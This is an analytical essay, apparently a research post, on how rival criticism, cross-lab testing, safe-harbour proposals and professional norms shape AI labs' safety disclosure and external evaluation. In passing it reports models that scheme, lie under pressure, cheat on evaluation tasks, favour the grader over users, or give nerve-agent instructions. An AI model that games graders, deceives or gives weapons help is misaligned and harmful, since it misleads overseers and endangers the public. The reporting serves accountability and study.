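In *paulb's quick takes*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter accepts that a loud resignation can have an impact but says it works only once and may leave less scrupulous people in charge. The commenter suggests "quiet quitting" instead: staying but doing little work, while blowing the whistle or supporting public education. This would hurt outside scrutiny, because a lab that suspected its safety staff of working against it would watch their contact with evaluators more closely. OpenAI already restricts whom Apollo Research can talk to.

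Halberstadt's suggestion that people set out their red lines publicly before they join is more promising, and it could apply directly to evaluation. Suppose 20 senior alignment researchers announced that they would leave any lab that ended its evaluators' access or blocked their conclusions. Managers would then know whom they could lose before they restricted evaluators, rather than having to guess from past resignations. The threat would be strongest if another lab with better terms was ready to hire all 20.

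## Does criticism from researchers at rival labs improve safety disclosure?

Researchers can put pressure on a lab they would never join by criticising it publicly. In July 2025, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for releasing a model without a system card. xAI published one the next month. Criticism from rivals has probably helped to get such documents published, but they may still contain poor evidence, and there is little sign that the criticism has won access for outside testers.

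### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a page for customers of Microsoft's cloud service. The day before, an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk and his team did not mention this in their hour-long launch event, as Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) pointed out.

In a July 13 post on X, which KnowTechie links to, Anthropic safety researcher Samuel Marks called the launch of Grok 4 "reckless" because xAI had documented none of its safety testing. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reports that Marks wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. Marks also cited examples of Grok 4 looking up Musk's opinions before answering political questions.

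Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, made a longer complaint that month, reported in Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*. He had hesitated to speak because he worked for a competitor, but said "it's not about competition". xAI had published no system card and nothing about tests for dangerous capabilities, and Barak couldn't tell whether it had done any safety training. He said Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods. He also thought its "companion" characters would worsen users' emotional dependence on chatbots.

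Dan Hendrycks, a researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, quickly replied to the criticism. He wrote that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI did not answer Fortune's questions about a system card. This is some evidence that researchers feel obliged to answer one another even when a company ignores the press.

Marks was not the first to notice the omission. Willison (2025), an independent software developer, had complained about the missing card by July 12.

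xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date August 20, which is 42 days after the release and 38 days after Marks's post. ("Model card" is another name for a system card.) It reports how often Grok 4 refused harmful requests, resisted attempts to trick it, lied under pressure and showed political bias, and how much it knew about biology, chemistry and hacking. On text-only questions from a virology test it scored up to 71%, compared with 22.1% for human experts. xAI said it had added filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons, and judged the overall risk to be low.

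The card lists the tests xAI ran, as Marks had asked, but gives much less evidence that xAI ran them properly. xAI reported that Grok 4 answered no more than 1% of the harmful requests in xAI's own test set, even when users tried to get round the safeguards. According to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, after the card appeared the model still gave detailed instructions for making sarin, a nerve agent, to anyone who simply asked. It stopped doing so some days later. AI Lab Watch suspected that xAI's private test questions were unrealistic, and criticised the company for relying on safeguards without red-teaming them (having people look for new ways to break them). The card does not mention the companion characters.

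The evidence on honesty has a similar weakness. Grok 4 contradicted its own beliefs on 43% of the questions in a test called MASK. xAI's safety framework, published at about the same time, sets the acceptable limit at anything below 50%. In one MASK question that AI Lab Watch cites, a model is told to promote a zoo, and a visitor asks whether the zoo has living mammoths. A model that lies about this may simply be following its instructions too closely. Its answer is weak evidence of whether it would secretly pursue its own aims, the danger that worries alignment researchers most.

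The card contains almost nothing about external evaluation. xAI cites "third-party testing" as evidence that Grok 4 was worse at hacking than a human professional, but does not name the tester. AI Lab Watch found that the first version of the card named the tester as the UK AI Security Institute and included a paragraph on its results. According to that paragraph, Grok 4 without its safeguards could plausibly have helped a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, as could other leading models. xAI deleted the paragraph on August 21 or 22 without announcing the change or updating the card's date.

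Nobody outside seems to know why. The institute may have objected to the wording, or xAI may have disliked the publicity. Either way, outsiders had tested the model, and xAI then told the public less about it. We also don't know when xAI gave the institute access, so we can't credit the July criticism for that access.

### Other reasons for xAI to publish

xAI had not published safety tests for earlier versions of Grok either, so something probably changed in the summer of 2025. The rivals' criticism is one candidate, and European law is another. On July 31 xAI said it would sign part of the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI, Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. The law that the code helps companies comply with began to apply to general-purpose models on August 2, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* (2025).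 xAI published its card 18 days later, and mentioned in it that Grok 4 was available to customers in the EU. The European Commission lists xAI as a signatory of the safety and security chapter alone.

A company that has to show regulators how it manages risk must write much of this material anyway. xAI also took six months to update its safety framework, after promising in a draft to do so within three. The rivals' criticism may have brought the card forward by a few weeks, or persuaded xAI to publish what it would otherwise have shown only to regulators.

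xAI has kept publishing cards long after the July criticism faded, which suggests that it has a more lasting reason. The quality has improved less. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) both reuse the private refusal test from the Grok 4 card. In xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* the company wrote that the card's primary purpose was to detail the model's capabilities. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute moved xAI from fourth place to seventh in its safety index, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that xAI had received a failing grade.

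One clear improvement is that xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) includes a dated list of changes, which records that xAI corrected its self-harm and MASK results five days after publication. Readers can at least see that those numbers changed, which they could not do with the 2025 deletion.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1

Google was also late with its documents in 2025, but most of its prominent critics did not work at rival labs. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25 without a model card, and later called the release "experimental". *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes criticism from a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute and an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group. Nolan and Kahn also asked Google whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, and Google did not answer.

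The first card appeared on April 16, after 22 days, and did not mention external testing. Twelve days later, Google published a longer version that mentioned outside testers but did not name them. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, says in its *Open Letter Background Information* that Google's further reports that spring did not name them either.

In August, 60 British lawmakers signed PauseAI's open letter accusing Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it had signed in 2024. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name its outside testers and say when they tested (Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, but it also told TIME that the testers included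 the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that the institute had received the model only after its release.

Google told the lawmakers and reporters who had tested its model, whereas xAI had named its outside tester and then deleted the name. Google may have been more open because its AI division is based in London, where these lawmakers could one day regulate it. But its answer came five months after the model's release, too late for anyone to request a government test beforehand.

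OpenAI conceded the least. It said in April 2025 that it would not publish a system card for GPT-4.1 because other OpenAI models were better on many benchmarks. That reason is weak, since a model can do harm even if its maker has more capable ones. When Marks criticised xAI, he acknowledged that Google and OpenAI also had "issues", but argued that they at least tested their models and documented the results.

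| Model | Document | Evidence | Outside access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Card after 42 days | Many test results, some with attempts to get round the safeguards, but no reported red-teaming | The UK institute tested it; xAI then deleted the institute's name |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Card after 22 days, longer version after 34 | Details of specific tests in the longer version | Google named four testers after five months; the UK institute had no access before release |
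| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI declined to publish a card | Some results in August 2025, from a joint exercise with Anthropic | Anthropic tested it after release |

In all three cases, critics got more information than the company had first offered, but none shows a company giving an outside tester new access because of the criticism.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

On August 27, 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests that each had designed and run on the other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025), and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI accessed the Claude models through the public API, and both companies switched off some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests.

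OpenAI found that the Claude models were very good at keeping secrets when instructed to. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On factual questions, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time, whereas o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers. In tests for scheming, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates.

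Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic saw no serious misalignment in any of OpenAI's models. Anthropic found o3 the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. A competitor therefore published evidence of a fault in GPT-4.1 four months after OpenAI declined to publish a system card for it.

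OpenAI called the exercise an "external evaluation", which is accurate because neither company owns or manages the other, but the testers were not independent. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that the companies expected the results to help businesses choose between models, so each had a commercial interest in what it found. Each also knew that the other was writing a report about it. A company might exaggerate its rival's faults to win customers, or play them down in the hope of similar treatment, and readers can't correct for the bias without knowing its direction.

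Commercial disputes can also threaten a lab's access to a competitor's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude except for benchmarking and safety evaluations. This exception is sensible, but evaluators shouldn't have to depend on a competitor's goodwill.

Tests can be biased unintentionally. In one test, OpenAI took conversations that people had found would make its own models break their instructions, and replayed them to other models. The Claude models did well, as OpenAI expected, because the attacks were aimed at OpenAI's models. Claude might have failed against attacks designed for it. In one of the jailbreak tests, the Claude models looked worse than o3 until OpenAI allowed for mistakes by the automatic grader. OpenAI reported those mistakes, but a less scrupulous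 competitor could have left them out.

The testing was also shallower than METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, for which METR used non-public evidence. A lab would be especially reluctant to show a competitor its training methods or security, so cross-testing will probably remain limited to finished models. OpenAI said the British and American government institutes could help standardise such tests.

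Still, OpenAI learned from the exercise and valued the unusual scenarios Anthropic had tried, though it was already working on most of the weaknesses Anthropic found. The results came out after OpenAI had launched GPT-5, too late to affect the release of the models Anthropic had tested.

### What rivals have little reason to criticise

Rival researchers can readily notice when a safety document is missing or thin, because they write such documents themselves. Their motives hardly matter when they point out a missing card, which anyone can check, but matter more when they make claims that outsiders can't verify. Marks wrote that other labs "at least do something, anything" to assess safety before release and that xAI did not. Hendrycks denied this, and xAI's card doesn't settle the dispute because it doesn't give the dates of the company's tests.

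Criticism is more persuasive when it goes against the critic's interests. Microsoft offered xAI's Grok 4 to its customers but told them that, in its tests, the model was less aligned than other models the company offered directly through the same service. Microsoft had a commercial reason to keep quiet, although it also owns part of OpenAI, which competes with xAI.

To improve disclosure, criticism also has to reach people the company needs. Alignment researchers read what Marks and Barak write, and some may turn down a job at a lab with a bad reputation. But xAI had only a few safety staff, according to AI Lab Watch, so it had few people inside who might feel embarrassed or threaten to leave. The same criticism would probably hurt Anthropic or Google DeepMind more, because they depend more on alignment researchers.

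Researchers at rival labs have the least reason to criticise practices that their own employer shares. In October 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) described how both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over evaluators' publications because they were worried about trade secrets. If an Anthropic researcher attacked OpenAI's redaction rules, OpenAI could point to Anthropic's. The former OpenAI researchers who criticised the company's narrow terms for evaluators no longer had an employer to protect. Some people criticise their own lab while working there, as Evan Hubinger did, but a company can't be relied on to employ someone like him. Criticism from rivals may therefore do more to bring the worst lab up to the usual standard than to raise that standard.

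Writers outside the industry can fill some of this gap. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's August report and concluded that the company had revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose, though he had at first been sceptical of such reports. His praise is more credible than a competitor's attack would be, because he gains little if Anthropic looks good or bad.

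Suspicion of commercial motives grew in 2026. In September Uljan Sharka, who runs the European AI company Domyn, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of lying about safety (VandeHei, 2026, *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*). It is much harder to check whether a company is lying than whether it has published a card, so readers have to give more thought to what Sharka stands to gain. The large labs face the same suspicion when they warn about AI in general. Stokel-Walker observes that their warnings come just as cheaper Chinese models are eroding their commercial advantage (2026, *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*).

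A researcher who wants to criticise a rival could reduce this suspicion by asking the same questions of their own employer. Good questions can be drawn from the British lawmakers' demands to Google: how long after public release the safety report appeared, who outside the company tested the model, and when. If Barak had published OpenAI's answers for GPT-4.1 beside xAI's for Grok 4, he would have embarrassed both companies, and xAI would have found it harder to dismiss him as a competitor.

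## Does standing among machine-learning researchers lead labs to commission evaluations?

When researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI in 2025, they were counting on xAI to care what other researchers thought of it. A lab that cares might invite outside evaluators before being criticised, because that is what a respectable lab does. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to want the approval of the small community that studies AI alignment. They have been less responsive to machine-learning researchers in general, who asked in 2024 for legal protection to test the labs' models and were still asking a year later.

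### What legitimacy is

Sociologists call this kind of approval legitimacy. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) defines it, roughly, as a general perception that an organisation's actions are proper by the norms and beliefs of some group. Reputation ranks organisations against each other, but legitimacy is closer to a pass mark, so a mediocre hospital still counts as a proper hospital. *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy* (Thaler et al., 2026) explains that organisations want legitimacy because it helps them gain support and the resources they need to survive. For a lab, those resources include researchers.

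Suchman distinguished three forms of legitimacy. People grant pragmatic legitimacy out of self-interest, as when academics think better of a lab that gives them free use of its models. They grant moral legitimacy because they think the conduct is right, for example because they believe companies shouldn't mark their own safety tests. A practice has cognitive legitimacy when it is so familiar that people would find its absence strange, as most doctors would if a new drug went on sale without being tried on patients. Outside testing of AI models hasn't reached that point, since labs still announce it as news.

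### Professional norms and empty ceremonies

Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organisations in the same field become similar partly because they hire from the same professions. Suppose a surgeon who is used to monthly meetings about patients who died moves to a hospital that has none. She finds this odd and starts them, though no law requires it and no patient asked for it. An AI researcher who expects strangers to try to reproduce her results might bring that expectation to a lab. DiMaggio and Powell described two other causes of similarity, which were pressure from governments and imitation of other organisations when nobody is sure what works.

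If professional norms explain why labs commission external evaluations, labs that hire from the same pool of researchers should adopt similar practices before any government asks them to. The evaluations should also resemble scientific work, with evaluators choosing their own methods and publishing enough detail for others to dispute their findings.

In 1977, John Meyer and Brian Rowan proposed the more cynical theory that organisations adopt practices outsiders expect to see, then keep those practices separate from their actual work. A company might appoint an ethics officer, publicise the appointment, and consult her only after each decision is final. If labs behave this way, we should expect them to publicise their evaluations, keep evaluators away from training and internal use, and change nothing in response to the findings.

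Some of the evidence contradicts Meyer and Rowan. In 2025 OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in fields such as biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user could achieve. Outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the method, and OpenAI changed it in response. OpenAI then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Academics reply to a journal's referees in the same way, so the exercise seems to follow a norm that researchers brought with them from academia.

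METR's November assessment of Anthropic is harder to classify. Anthropic removed most of the informative evidence, as a company that wanted only the appearance of scrutiny would, but it also let METR publish a table of what was missing, which such a company would be unlikely to allow. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it, so readers might still have disagreed about it even if they had seen everything.

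There is less evidence that evaluators affect when a model is released. OpenAI's 2025 account of how outside assessors have shaped its decisions includes examples of improved tests and expert ratings, but none of a postponed launch.

### Whom the labs address

When a company explains why it uses evaluators, its choice of audience is informative even if the explanation is not candid. The clearest appeal to researchers is OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, from December 2024, which invited safety and security researchers to apply to test the company's next frontier models. OpenAI hoped that the "broader safety community" would bring fresh perspectives and develop new evaluations.

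By May 2026 OpenAI was also writing for officials. It hoped that its advice in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) would inform national and international standards, and it wanted evaluation reports to be detailed enough for "decision makers" to understand.

| Statement | Main reasons | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2024 | Fresh perspectives and new evaluations | Safety and security researchers |
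| OpenAI, November 2025 | Validation of safety claims, protection against blind spots, trust | The public in general, and organisations that test models |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | More reliable evaluations and common standards | Evaluators, decision makers and standards bodies |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Accountability without publishing secrets | The public |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | A "clearer view" of how labs manage risks | "People" |

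OpenAI does not present customers or academics as people whose approval it wants in either of its longest statements, from November 2025 and May 2026. The Frontier Model Forum, the large labs' industry association, instead supports outside assessment on practical grounds, saying it can help in specialised or classified fields where a company may lack the data or expertise to run its own tests.

OpenAI also gives different audiences the same explanation for using outside testers. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it says that they "add an additional layer of validation for key risks". The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* contains almost the same sentence from OpenAI. The institute, a campaigning nonprofit, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, presumably worry about different things, so the shared wording is weak evidence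 of what either persuaded OpenAI to do.

Labs are unlikely to advertise pressure from researchers, so the technical content of their statements is better evidence of researchers' influence than the audiences the statements name. In September 2026 OpenAI defined a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, which should come with its assumptions and limits, as Constantin describes. The May playbook reads like advice to authors on writing a methods section. It gives the example of METR's test of GPT-5.4, in which the estimate of the model's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after METR's reviewers discounted the tasks on which the model had cheated. OpenAI wants evaluators to report such corrections.

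But labs can also influence evaluators' norms. In the same playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators who measure its models' abilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding tool. The request has a good technical basis, because a model may do worse with a simpler tool than the one its users would have. Still, a company that helps decide what a proper evaluation looks like is partly setting the standard by which researchers will judge it. Evaluators have begun to write their own standards. Transluce will describe the conditions of its work at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum.

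### The request for a safe harbour

In March 2024, machine-learning researchers asked the labs for more outside scrutiny. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), a paper with 23 authors, pointed out that AI companies' terms of service forbid most attempts to make a model misbehave. These terms discourage criminals, but also researchers who want to test whether a model would help criminals. Companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

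Longpre and colleagues asked companies to protect good-faith research in two ways. Companies would promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed agreed rules for disclosing flaws (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts for the research (a technical safe harbour). To stop criminals from posing as academics, a company could let universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers. Alternatively, it could give researchers a transparent way to appeal suspensions.

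An open letter to OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google, Midjourney and others made the same request. More than 300 people had signed it by mid-March, according to ETCentric's *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools*. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) lists among them Percy Liang of Stanford, Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, the journalist Julia Angwin and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

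The request is a good test of whether labs want the approval of researchers at large, because the signatories included some of the best-known academics in the field. It was also easier to grant than embedded evaluation, since a company could have met most of it by rewriting its terms and its rules for suspending accounts.

OpenAI's lawyers were taking a different position at the time. In a copyright lawsuit, they described the *New York Times*' testing of ChatGPT as "hacking", ETCentric reports. Gathering evidence for a lawsuit differs from academic research into safety flaws, but an academic who read this claim would have had reason to be careful.

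A year later, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) were still asking for legal safe harbours in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. This time they borrowed more from computer security. They proposed that researchers file flaw reports in a standard format and that companies run disclosure programmes modelled on bug bounties, which reward people for reporting software faults. A shared system would pass reports between companies, because a trick that works on one model often works on others.

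OpenAI's early-access programme of December 2024 gave some researchers the early access they wanted, but on different terms, since they had to apply and OpenAI chose among them. Longpre and colleagues had criticised such programmes nine months earlier for favouring people with connections. They reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helped, and said that applicants without connections might never hear back. They also feared that researchers who depended on a company's goodwill would look for milder flaws, or share the worst ones only with friends.

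The labs had some reason to hesitate. A safe harbour lets people the company has not chosen study whatever they like, and a published trick for getting weapons advice out of a model is dangerous no matter who found it. But choosing who tests a model also protects the company from embarrassment. Since 2024 the labs have given deeper access to a few evaluators they picked, which suggests that they dislike the safe harbour because it takes that choice away.

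### What conferences and journals reward

Academic careers depend on publication, so conferences and journals could encourage external evaluation by asking for it. But they mostly reward the people who design tests. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has had a track for datasets and benchmarks since 2021, and the safe-harbour paper appeared at ICML, another leading conference. Neither conference gives a lab credit for letting an outsider run one of these tests on an unreleased model. The NeurIPS author checklist includes questions on reproducibility and safeguards, but none on whether anyone independent has tested the model.

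The labs also need conferences less than they used to. They describe their frontier models mainly in system cards, which they can publish on their own websites without having to pass peer review.

Peer review can improve safety disclosure when a company submits to it. In September 2025, *Nature* published a paper on R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A referee had complained that the manuscript contained too little about safety tests, and DeepSeek added more. But anyone had been able to download R1 since January, so the referees could not influence its release.

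OpenAI's contracts with evaluators accommodate researchers' need to publish, but give OpenAI control over any result that comes early enough to affect a launch. According to excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, testers may use their work in academic publications if the use is not commercial, reveals nothing confidential and has OpenAI's written approval. Everything an unreleased model produces is confidential, though the excerpts relax this for academic work on a version the public can already use.

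### Transparency scores and outside testing

Academics also try to influence labs by grading them. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models helps produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their data, models and products. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in December 2025. The fall probably overstates the change in disclosure, because the 2025 index added new questions and companies, including xAI, which scored 14.

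IBM, which doesn't make frontier models, scored 95 on the index, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Labs that valued their standing among academics should have been competing for a high score. The index report suggests that those five avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little incentive to lead. This fits the idea that a company needs only a certain level of legitimacy and gains little from exceeding it.

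However, the index is a poor measure of external evaluation. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI scores zero on disclosing how it acquired the training data for o3 and o4-mini. Yet OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had given outside testers early versions of o3 and the final launch candidate. A lab can be secretive with the public and fairly open with a few evaluators, so a falling transparency score doesn't mean outside testing is declining.

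Comparing the labs' outside testing doesn't help much either. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably depend more on alignment researchers than Meta and xAI do. All of them except xAI took part in METR's pilot in early 2026. xAI's absence is what we would expect if standing among alignment researchers mattered, but if one of the five had stayed out at random, there would have been a 40% chance that it was Meta or xAI. Meta's participation also needs some other explanation.

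### Alignment researchers and everyone else

Most machine-learning researchers have never worked on whether a model might deceive its developers. They greatly outnumber alignment researchers, but each matters less to a lab's safety work. Their survey answers are also a poor guide to what they would do about audits. Alignment researchers are few, often know each other, and move between labs and evaluators.

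Lab researchers and outside evaluators also write papers together. Before Apollo Research sent staff to work inside OpenAI, the two organisations had jointly tested OpenAI's methods for training models not to scheme and studied how awareness of being evaluated affects models' behaviour. In another joint project, they found that as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly put satisfying the grader ahead of what users or OpenAI's leaders had asked for. An OpenAI researcher who has worked with Apollo on such results will find it natural to let Apollo check the next model.

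Gyges sees this closeness as a reason for distrust, and Longpre and colleagues complained about it as favouritism. A lab that gives access to its researchers' friends may gain legitimacy with them but lose it with academics who can't get a suspended account restored.

A lab's choice of evaluators is a clue to whose approval it wants. OpenAI could probably have met its White House pledge with a large accounting firm, but it chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz called them "credible partners", though he thought the access was too narrow. OpenAI's published protocols for these assessors also cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, as a professional auditor would expect. Anthropic seems to have several audiences in mind, since METR has standing among alignment researchers and Accenture is much better known to businesses and governments.

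Skill could also explain the choice, since few organisations can do this work. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Buying an evaluator would destroy its independence, so OpenAI must have wanted Goodfire mainly for its researchers' skill. Skill is a weaker explanation for choosing METR and Transluce, because their main product is a public report.

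### GPT-4 and the White House Accord

The best evidence for researchers' influence comes from an early evaluation. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, where METR began, test whether the model could act dangerously on its own. The White House obtained its first voluntary commitments from AI companies only that July, and the British and American governments announced their AI safety institutes in November. Few customers were probably asking for such a test. The idea that an outsider should check a model for dangerous autonomy was then common mainly among alignment researchers, who worked at both OpenAI and the Center. This fits DiMaggio and Powell's account of how professionals spread shared norms across organisations.

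The later spread of evaluation is harder to credit to researchers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December the companies agreed with a government task force to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, though it lists SpaceX, now xAI's owner, instead of xAI. Nvidia mainly sells chips, and xAI has done little to win alignment researchers' approval, yet both made the same promise as Anthropic. Government pressure explains that much better than professional norms do. Anthropic itself mentioned the Accord at the start of its October announcement about METR.

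The promise could easily lead to the empty ceremonies that Meyer and Rowan described. It is voluntary, and Stan notes that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could hire a firm on December 31, announce it, and give the firm very little to examine.

The companies' choice of auditors will help distinguish between the two explanations. If Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX hire consulting firms while OpenAI and Anthropic keep the evaluators that alignment researchers respect, government pressure probably explains why all six companies have an auditor, and standing among researchers may help explain which auditor each one chose. If all six choose whichever firm asks for the least access, the labs care less about researchers' approval than the events of 2023 suggest.
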